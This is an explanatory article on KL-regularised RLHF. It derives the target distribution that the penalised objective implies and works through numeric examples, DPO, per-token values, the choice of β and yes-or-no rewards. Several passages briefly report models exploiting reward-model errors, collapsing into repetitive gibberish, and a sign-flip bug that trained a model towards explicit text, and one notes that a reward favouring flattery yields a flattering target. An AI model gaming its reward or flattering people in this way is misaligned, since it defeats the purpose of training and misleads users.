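# The target distribution implied by KL-regularised RLHF, and how far it predicts the trained model

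## Language models as distributions, and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 also include a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself.

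The penalty's mathematics treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a whole string as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, times the probability of a marker that ends the text. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, then gives the end marker a probability of 0.5. The response "Paris" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The other 0.6 is spread across all other possible responses, sensible or not, and practically none of them has a probability of exactly zero.

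The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, gives response y the probability π(y|x) on prompt x. Training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage of training, and the policy usually starts as an exact copy of it. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one, training cannot make some responses more likely without making others less likely, so rewards also affect the probabilities of responses that nobody scored.

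### Where the reward comes from

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but people can say which of two responses they like better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built their reward out of such choices. They had first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, and found that the scores drifted and that good labellers used the scale differently. Comparisons worked better. From the comparisons they trained a separate network, the reward model, which gives any response a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

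P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The formula predicts an even split when scores are equal, and a lead of 2 points means the higher-scoring response should win about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score on a given prompt changes no prediction, and the absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four responses at a time, and the formula extends directly to that case.

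The data behind such a reward are noisy. On a task about cheerful text, two labellers picked the same favourite out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time. The reward model also learns mostly from responses that resemble the reference model's, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model can exploit errors in such a reward model when optimised against it.

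Training for mathematics or programming often doesn't need a reward model. In the simplest arrangement, described in Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an automatic checker returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and training raises the share of 1s. Verifiable rewards like this have become a standard way to improve reasoning. The main algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined them with the same penalty that RLHF uses. Some researchers have recently dropped the penalty in this setting, arguing that it holds the model back when the reasoning is long.

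### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The penalty needs a number for the distance between two distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over all responses, and with natural logarithms the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

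Two possible responses, A and B, are enough to see this. Let the reference model give each a probability of 0.5, and let the policy after training give A 0.99 and B 0.01. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

This is the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

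If the policy's probability of producing B falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69 nats. The forward KL becomes infinite, because the reference model still produces B half the time. More generally, Lambert explains that reverse KL is large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model, while forward KL is large when the policy puts too little probability on text that is likely under the reference model. Dropping a good response therefore adds only a fairly small reverse KL penalty.

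RLHF uses the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model. One advantage is that it is easy to estimate. The estimate is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of each response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Training already generates these samples.

### The objective

Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

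where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The coefficient β sets how much reward must come in to justify one nat of movement. With a large β the policy hardly leaves the reference model; with a small β the reward dominates.

In practice, the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward for each response. Ziegler and colleagues trained on r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 2.3β, because log 10 ≈ 2.3. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a bonus. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one changes for the same response as the policy changes.

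### Training on the reward alone

The effect of setting β = 0 is easiest to see with a very simple reward. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward of 1 if the text contained a chosen word and 0 if it did not. One such word was "Paris", which appears in about 5 of every 10,000 texts the original model writes. The model trained on the reward alone produced text with very little variety and repeated the name over and over, even though a second mention earned nothing more and countless ordinary sentences contain the word.

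The samples that Khalifa and colleagues printed for another word, "Vampire", show how bad this gets. One string, "The" followed by "Vampire" repeated many times, appeared 1,576 times in 10,000 samples, and a near-copy appeared 1,370 times. A plausible explanation is that raising the word's probability at every position is the simplest way to make sure it appears at least once. The reward doesn't penalise the repetition, because a page of "Vampire" gets the same score as a good sentence containing the word.

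Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes the problem, which would remain even with a perfect reward and a perfect search. If one response scores highest, the policy with the greatest average reward always produces that response. If several responses tie for the highest score, as they do here, the average reward is the same however the policy divides its probability among them, even if one gets all of it.

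The KL penalty separates policies that receive the same reward. In the Paris example, a policy could always mention Paris while keeping the relative probabilities that the reference model gives to sentences mentioning it. This raises the probability of mentioning Paris from 0.0005 to 1, so the reverse KL is log(1/0.0005), or about 7.6 nats. If a policy instead always writes the same sentence mentioning Paris, its reverse KL is minus the log of that sentence's probability under the reference model. A probability of e⁻⁴⁰ is not unusual for a sentence of moderate length, and it gives a reverse KL of 40 nats. Both policies receive a reward of 1. After subtracting β times the KL, the varied policy scores 0.24 at β = 0.1 and the repetitive one scores −3. At β = 0.2 even the varied policy scores −0.52, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The best policy at each β lies between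 the reference model and the varied policy.

Learned rewards fail in the same way. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier's output as the reward and no penalty. The continuations reached an average score equivalent to 99.97% "positive" but read like this: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without reference to any earlier model, made the text a little more varied, but it was still gibberish. Encouraging variety was therefore not enough, and the penalty seems to help because it compares the model with one that already writes well.

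### Where the penalty came from

The objective is older than large language models. Dymetman traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 in optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system. In the branch called KL control, an agent is rewarded for a task and penalised for deviating from some prior way of behaving.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied this to models that generate sequences. They started with a network trained to write melodies by predicting the next note, but its tunes wandered without any theme. Rules from music theory could supply a reward, but nobody thought the rules captured what makes a melody beautiful. Earlier systems had also started from a trained network, but then let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues instead kept a frozen copy of the network and penalised the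 new one for diverging from it. They reasoned that neither the data nor the reward could be fully trusted, so each should be used to correct the other. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as clearly more pleasing than the original network's. The method also raised the share of chemically valid outputs when it was used to generate molecules written as strings of characters.

Ziegler and colleagues combined the existing penalty with a reward learned from human feedback, which is essentially the method used today. They used the penalty to preserve some randomness in the policy and to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty was also part of the definition of their style tasks, because they asked labellers to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

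A coding error in the same project reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still stayed close to natural language, but it was trained to produce whatever labellers liked least. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Staying close to the reference model kept the text fluent but did not stop its content from following a bad reward.

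Adding the penalty does not guarantee variety either. Two runs in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues used the same form of penalised objective. One, on "Vampire", produced many different and mostly readable sentences. The other, which used a classifier for "very positive" text, produced one sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and a second sentence 3,560 times.

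Given a reward, a reference model and a β, one can partly predict what the trained model will do before training it, because the objective has an exact optimum. That optimum is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. How close a real training run will come to it is much harder to predict.

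## Deriving the target that the objective implies

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the response with the highest reward is also the least likely. Let β be 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the sum of the three products so that the probabilities add up to one.

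| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.21 |

The products add up to about 1.75. This sum is the normalising constant, Z. Response C has become four times as likely, but it still appears only about a fifth of the time, and A remains the most likely response despite having the lowest reward. For any prompt x the recipe is

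π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The distribution π\* is the implied target.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)].

Now take β outside the sum. The reward becomes r(y)/β, which is the same as log exp(r(y)/β), and it can join the reference probability inside one logarithm:

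J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · [log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) − log π(y)].

The expression inside the first logarithm is the "Product" column of the table, and by the definition of the target it equals Z · π\*(y). Substituting gives

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · [log Z + log π\*(y) − log π(y)].

Since log Z is the same for every response and the policy's probabilities add up to one, log Z comes out of the sum. What remains is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

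J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this derivation, and Dymetman states the result as a proposition. The reverse KL divergence in the last line measures the distance to the target, while the penalty in the original objective, also a reverse KL, measures the distance to the reference model.

The policy cannot change β log Z, so the only way to raise J is to bring the policy closer to the target. The divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target (Gibbs' inequality), so the target is the only maximum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that, during training, the direction that raises the objective fastest (its gradient) is also the direction that reduces the reverse KL to the target fastest.

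The identity holds in the example. The highest possible value of J is 0.5 · log 1.75, or about 0.28. An untrained policy is identical to the reference model, so it incurs no penalty and scores its average reward, 0.175. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.209 nats, and half of that is the 0.105 by which it falls short of the maximum. A policy that always gives the best response, C, gets the full reward of 1, but its KL from the reference model is log 20, or 3.0 nats, so it scores −0.50, much worse than the untrained policy.

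### Conditions

The derivation requires β to be above zero and the reward and reference model to stay fixed. If training changes either one, the formula gives a target for the current update and need not describe where the whole run will settle (*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, 2026). The same paper warns that the penalty guarantees "a finite local target, not a good one", so if the reward favours the wrong answer, the target does too.

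Z must also be finite. With three responses it always is, but real responses can have any length, so there may be infinitely many of them. Suppose the reference model has one possible response of each length n, with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is one point per token. At β = 1 the terms of Z are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow with n, so the sum is infinite. No best policy exists, because a policy that always writes n tokens scores n − n · log 2, or about 0.31n, which grows without limit as n increases. Dymetman excludes such cases by assuming that the reward has an upper limit. A cap on response length also works, provided every reward is finite.

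A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target, however high its reward, because giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. Exact zeros are rare, but a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ can have the same effect in practice, because training will almost never sample the response.

Another assumption is that the policy can be any distribution, but a network with a fixed set of parameters can't represent them all. Dymetman shows that the identity still holds under this restriction. Among the policies that the network can represent, the one with the highest J is still the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target. But that smallest KL may be above zero, and two quite different policies may both attain it.

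The derivation above applies to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own Z and its own target. The full objective averages β log Z(x) − β · KL over the training prompts. If the policy could set its responses to each prompt independently, it wouldn't matter how often a prompt appeared, as long as it appeared sometimes. In a real network, frequency can matter because prompts share parameters, and an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. The formula also gives a target for prompts that never appear in training, but the objective doesn't push the policy towards it, so the model's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

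### What the formula fixes

Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't require Z, since it cancels. GX-Chen and colleagues write the comparison as

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

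In the example, the reference model produces C once for every 14 times it produces A. Dividing the reward gap of 1 by 0.5 gives 2, so the target multiplies the odds of C against A by e² ≈ 7.4 and produces C once for every 1.9 times it produces A. This calculation uses the reference probabilities and rewards of only these two responses.

If two responses have the same reward, the second term is zero and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for ideal reinforcement learning. If one correct solution was ten times as common as another before training, it should still be ten times as common afterwards.

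Because of this property, the table above is also exact for a model with millions of possible responses but only three possible answers, provided the reward depends only on the answer. A, B and C then each stand for a group of responses, such as all the ways of phrasing one answer. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL divergence into a part between groups and a part within them. The reward does not depend on the mix of phrasings within a group, so the best policy keeps the reference model's mix and changes only the probabilities of the groups.

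Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the target, and the constant can differ between prompts. If the three rewards were 10, 10.5 and 11, each product in the table would be e²⁰ times as large, and so would Z, so the target would be the same. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because the absolute level of its rewards has no meaning. The level can still affect training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that unless a suitable baseline is subtracted from the reward, the estimated gradient can be so noisy that training becomes unstable.

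Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the target as dividing β by c. Rewards of 0, 5 and 10 with β = 5 give the same 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A reported value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the reward gap divided by β as a single measure of how sharply the target separates good responses from bad ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this ratio at 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off earlier at the larger values, and the run with the smallest value ended with lower accuracy. The ratio therefore looks useful as a summary, but no two runs had the same ratio with different rewards and coefficients, so the experiment did not test whether rescaling the reward and changing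 β are interchangeable in practice.

Any response with positive reference probability and a finite reward also has positive probability in the target. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.5 that minimum is 13.5%, and response A keeps 57%. A finite penalty in the reward can therefore bring the probability of unwanted text close to zero, but not to zero. The difference may not matter in practice when β is small. At β = 0.001, a value that Jia and colleagues used, a reward gap of 1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴.

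### The target as a Bayesian update

Bayes' theorem also multiplies a starting probability by a factor and renormalises. The starting probability is the prior, and the factor is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Korbak and colleagues interpret the implied target this way, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior, or updated distribution.

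exp(r/β) can serve as a probability only if it is at most 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the target, and gives rewards of −1, −0.5 and 0 in the example. The likelihoods are then 0.135 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. If we draw 1,000 responses from the reference model and keep each one with a probability equal to its likelihood, we keep on average about 95 of the 700 As, 92 of the 250 Bs and all 50 Cs. These 237 responses are 40% A, 39% B and 21% C, which matches the target without any training.

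How literally to take the evidence depends on the reward. Korbak and colleagues give a case where the reading is exact: if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the target is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A score learned from comparisons isn't the log probability of an event like this. The "evidence" is then the assumption that a response is optimal, whose probability is defined as exp(r/β), and β determines how much weight that assumption gets. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the observation counts as almost absolute truth when the penalty is weak and barely moves the prior when the penalty is strong.

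Commenters on the blog version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* disagreed about whether one should aim for this posterior or simply for the best response, but the mathematics is the same either way.

Training by reinforcement learning corresponds to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. The approximation is the member of a chosen family of manageable distributions that has the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof for the penalised objective is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

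The distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between modelling and inference is probably the more useful part of the argument for someone running a training project. Modelling means deciding which distribution the model should have. Inference means getting samples from that distribution, either by training a network towards it or by filtering the reference model's outputs as above. Either can fail while the other succeeds. If the reward favours flattery, the target distribution will too, and a better optimiser will only bring the model closer to it. Even a sensible target doesn't help if training stops far from it.

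The two failures can produce similar output. When the penalised run by Khalifa and colleagues kept producing a sentence that thanked readers for supporting journalism, the target itself may have given that sentence a very high probability, or the target may have been varied and training may have failed to reach it. The remedy for the first problem is to change the reward, the reference model or β, and the remedy for the second is to change the training.

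### Direct preference optimisation

The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So if the optimal policy is known, the reward is known too, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on this rearrangement. They put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only reward differences count, so β log Z(x), the part nobody can compute, cancels:

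P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))))).

DPO trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under this formula, without training a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. In the three-response example, the target gives C an implicit reward of 0.5 · log(0.211/0.05) ≈ 0.72 and A an implicit reward of 0.5 · log(0.400/0.70) ≈ −0.28. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between their original rewards, so the formula predicts that people prefer C to A 73% of the time.

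DPO and penalised reinforcement learning therefore have the same ideal optimum, provided they share the reference model, β and the reward. For DPO, sharing the reward means that the recorded choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that reward, and that there are enough comparisons to determine the reward differences between all the responses. Real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. On the rest, the reward model in ordinary RLHF and the DPO policy extrapolate differently, so the two methods can produce different policies even from the same data.

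DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, may produce different models even with ample information about the reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared 22 runs of several methods. At every distance from the reference model, DPO achieved more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. Both methods had the same target, so the gap came from how they approximated it. The comparison doesn't show how close either one came to the target.

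It follows from the rearrangement that any trained policy π that gives positive probability to every response is exactly the implied target for the reward β log(π/π_ref). The formula can therefore account for any such policy after the fact, and it predicts a model's behaviour only when the reward, the reference model and β are fixed in advance.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The derivation treats a response as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising the policy at each step is equivalent to penalising it over the whole sequence, provided all steps are weighted equally. The sum of the per-step penalties must include the choice of when to stop.

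Applying the target formula at each token, using only the reward received at that token, gives the wrong distribution. Suppose response A begins with "No", and B and C both begin with "Yes". The reference model starts with "Yes" 30% of the time, and after "Yes" it continues to B five times as often as to C. The reward arrives only at the end of the response, so the first token has a reward of zero whichever word it is, and the token-by-token calculation leaves "Yes" at 30%. The resulting probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. In the true target, B and C together have a probability of 0.60, so the probability of starting with "Yes" has to rise to 60%.

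The correct rule for a token uses the reward that can still follow it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set this out using a value function V, which for a reward that arrives at the end is

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's completions of that prefix. Each token's reference probability is multiplied by exp((V after the token − V before it)/β). After "Yes" the value is 0.63. The plain average of the reward there is 0.58, and the value is higher because the exponential gives extra weight to the better completion, C. A network trained towards the target has to learn these values implicitly for every prefix, which is much harder than scoring finished responses.

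Adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the target unchanged, but adding one to every token's reward can change it. The target depends only on each response's total reward, so moving reward between tokens in a response has no effect. A bonus of 0.1 per token gives longer responses a larger total, which shifts the target towards them.

A related mistake can occur in the gradient of the penalty. Choosing "Yes" also affects the penalty at the next token, where the policy and the reference model disagree about B and C. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two ways to write the gradient. The sequence-level version counts each token's own divergence and all the divergence that follows, while the token-level version counts only the token's own. Code that uses the token-level version computes a correct penalty for every token but doesn't follow the gradient of J.

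The derivation assumes that the policy chooses every token after the prompt. One commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* asked what happens when a model queries a search engine or talks to a person during training, so that the transcript contains text the policy didn't write. Reweighting whole transcripts by their reward would make lucky search results more frequent, but even the best policy can only reweight its own tokens. It can't change how likely the search engine is to return a particular reply to a given query.

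## Choosing the coefficient

In the three-response example, the target of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 belongs to β = 0.5. The same rewards and reference model give very different targets at other values:

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) | Average reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
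| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.79 |

Lowering β raises both the average reward and the KL. Throughout, C gains probability and A loses it, while B gains at first and then loses most of its probability to C.

These results follow from the earlier log-ratio rule for comparing two responses. Their log odds under the target are their log odds under the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. For C against B, the reference log odds are log(0.05/0.25) = −1.61 at every β. The reward difference of 0.5 adds 0.5 to this at β = 1, 2 at β = 0.25 and 5 at β = 0.1, so the target log odds go from −1.11 to 0.39 to 3.39. One point of reward therefore makes up for 1/β nats of log-probability under the reference model. This conversion rate, the tilt λ = 1/β, is often easier to think about than β.

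### Where two responses tie

Two responses are equally likely when their log odds are zero. Solving the rule for β gives

β_tie = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

For B and C this is 0.5/log 5, or about 0.31. At that value each has a probability of 0.39, and A has 0.22. As β falls, B overtakes A at about 0.49, and C overtakes A at about 0.38. The target's most likely response is therefore A when β is above 0.49, B between 0.49 and 0.31, and C below 0.31. A positive tie point exists only when the better response is less likely under the reference model. If it is already more likely, it stays ahead at every β.

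GX-Chen and colleagues checked the tie formula in a small simulation. Their policy was a list of 100 probabilities, one for each possible output, and they trained it for 3,000 gradient steps from a uniform start. The reward function had two peaks, one with a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other with a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a tie at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward peak at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10.

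The test was fairly easy to pass because the two values of β are far apart, on either side of the predicted switch, and because a list of 100 free probabilities can match any target exactly, which a language model can't. The simulation does show that ordinary gradient training finds the predicted balance when the policy can represent it exactly.

### Small coefficients and equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues warn that, under this rule, a small β turns small differences in reward into enormous odds. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward response is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other under the target. Even a difference of 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A learned reward model practically never gives two different texts the same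 score, so nearly all of the target's probability can end up on a handful of top-scoring responses, even though score differences this small may well be errors in the reward model.

The other warning is that equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds at every β. If a common correct solution starts at 9% and a rare one at 1%, lowering β can never take the rare one above 10%, so someone who wants to see it more often than that has to change something other than β. In another of their simulations, one of two equally rewarded peaks was 15 times as likely as the other both under the reference model and after training.

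One option is an entropy bonus. If the objective includes η times the policy's entropy as well as the KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

When η equals β, the probability ratio between the two correct solutions falls from 9:1 to 3:1. But the bonus flattens the whole reference distribution, so it also makes gibberish more likely relative to fluent text. It also weakens the effect of the reward, which is now divided by β + η instead of β.

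### Yes-or-no rewards

For a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the effect of β has an exact formula. Dymetman works this case out in full. Let p be the reference model's validity rate, the probability that one of its responses passes, and let μ be the target's validity rate. The target multiplies the weight of every passing response by exp(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone, so Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) and

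μ = p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

Put in terms of odds, this is simpler: the target's odds of passing are exp(1/β) times the reference model's odds. Solving for β gives the coefficient that produces a chosen validity rate:

β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p))).

The KL from the reference model follows too. Passing responses keep their proportions among themselves, and so do failing ones, so the only change is the shift of probability between the two groups:

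KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) = μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

To reach a validity rate of 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, β is infinite, which means no training. If it passes more often than that, the formula gives a negative β, because only penalising correct answers could lower the rate to 90%.

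Raising an already high validity rate takes a much smaller β but adds little KL. If the reference model passes 10% of the time (p = 0.1), a target with 90% validity has a KL of 1.76 nats from the reference. A β of 0.147 gives 99% validity at 2.22 nats, and a β of 0.110 gives 99.9% at 2.29 nats. The KL never exceeds −log p, which is 2.30 nats here.

That ceiling is the KL of the filtered model, which is the reference model with all failing responses removed and the rest in their old proportions. The varied policy in the "Paris" example, at 7.6 nats, was a filtered model. No other distribution that always passes is as close to the reference model. Dymetman proves this by showing that for any always-passing distribution q,

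KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) − log p,

which is smallest when q is the filtered model itself.

By Dymetman's theorem, the target converges to the filtered model as β goes to zero. The probability of each response converges, and the total variation distance and forward KL both go to zero. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and here it equals 1 − μ, the share of failing responses left in the target. The forward KL, averaged over the filtered model's responses, equals −log μ. If 90% of the target's responses are valid, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the forward KL is 0.105 nats. But the reverse KL is infinite at every β above zero, because the target always gives failing responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none.

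For a graded reward with a highest score, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on getting that score as β approaches zero. In the three-response example only C gets it, so the limit is the policy that always answers C. At a very small β, the target for a learned score may therefore be close to a single response, while the target for a yes-or-no check is practically the filtered model, which is as varied as the reference model's correct answers.

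At β = 0, the filtered model scores the same as every other policy that always passes. At any β above zero it scores higher than the others, but the margin shrinks along with β. In the Paris example, the varied policy's advantage of 32 nats over the repetitive one equals 3.2 points of reward at β = 0.1 but only 0.03 at β = 0.001. Such a weak incentive can easily have too little effect on training, and runs with a small β often collapse onto a few good responses.

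### One coefficient for many prompts

These formulas apply to a single prompt, and a training set contains easy and hard ones. At β = 0.228 the target multiplies the odds of passing by about 80 on every prompt, but the resulting validity rates are very uneven:

| Reference model passes | Target passes | KL from reference, nats | β needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 45% | 1.39 | 0.15 |
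| 10% | 90% | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The policy changes most on prompts of medium difficulty. It has little room to improve on the easy prompt, and on the hardest one, even a large increase in the odds of a correct response leaves most responses wrong.

An average pass rate doesn't show this. The reference model passes 15% of the time on average over these four prompts. With 15% as input, the formula gives a validity rate of 94% for the target, but the four targets actually average 60%. Raising that average to 90% takes a β of about 0.13, and the target then still passes only about 65% of the time on the hardest prompt.

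A fixed β trades reward against KL at the same rate on every prompt, and a success that the reference model rarely produces takes more KL to make common. The resulting unevenness may be reasonable if the aim is to raise the average without much drift, but it is a poor fit if the aim is to solve the hardest problems. Getting the same validity rate on every prompt requires a separate β for each one, as in the table's last column. Multiplying the rewards by a different factor for each prompt has the same effect on the targets.

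The spread of a learned reward's scores can differ between prompts. If the scores for one prompt's responses range over five points and those for another over half a point, the same β lets the reward change the first prompt's response distribution much more than the second's.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a way of adjusting β separately for each training example in DPO. The difficulty is that choosing between coefficients seems to require a trained model at each one. The paper uses an earlier result that gives the optimal policy at one coefficient from the optimal policy at another. For whole responses the relation is

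π\*(y) at β/k ∝ π_ref(y) · (π\*(y) at β / π_ref(y))^k.

We can check this on the three-response example, where lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 means k = 2. Squaring the probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, dividing each square by the response's reference probability and normalising gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, as in the first table.

For a language model, the paper applies the relation to each token by taking a weighted mean of the logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) of the trained and reference models. This is approximate, because the value of a first token depends on everything that can follow it and doesn't scale so simply with β. If B and C begin with "Yes" and A begins with "No", the token-level version gives A a probability of 0.16, while the true target gives 0.13. This error hardly matters when previewing the effect of another β. A bigger worry is that the preview assumes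 the trained model has reached its own target.

### What to hold fixed

The simplest approach is to choose β before training and keep it constant. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. On that scale, β = 0.1 means that one standard deviation of reward offsets 10 nats of KL divergence, and the same is true for any other reward model rescaled this way.

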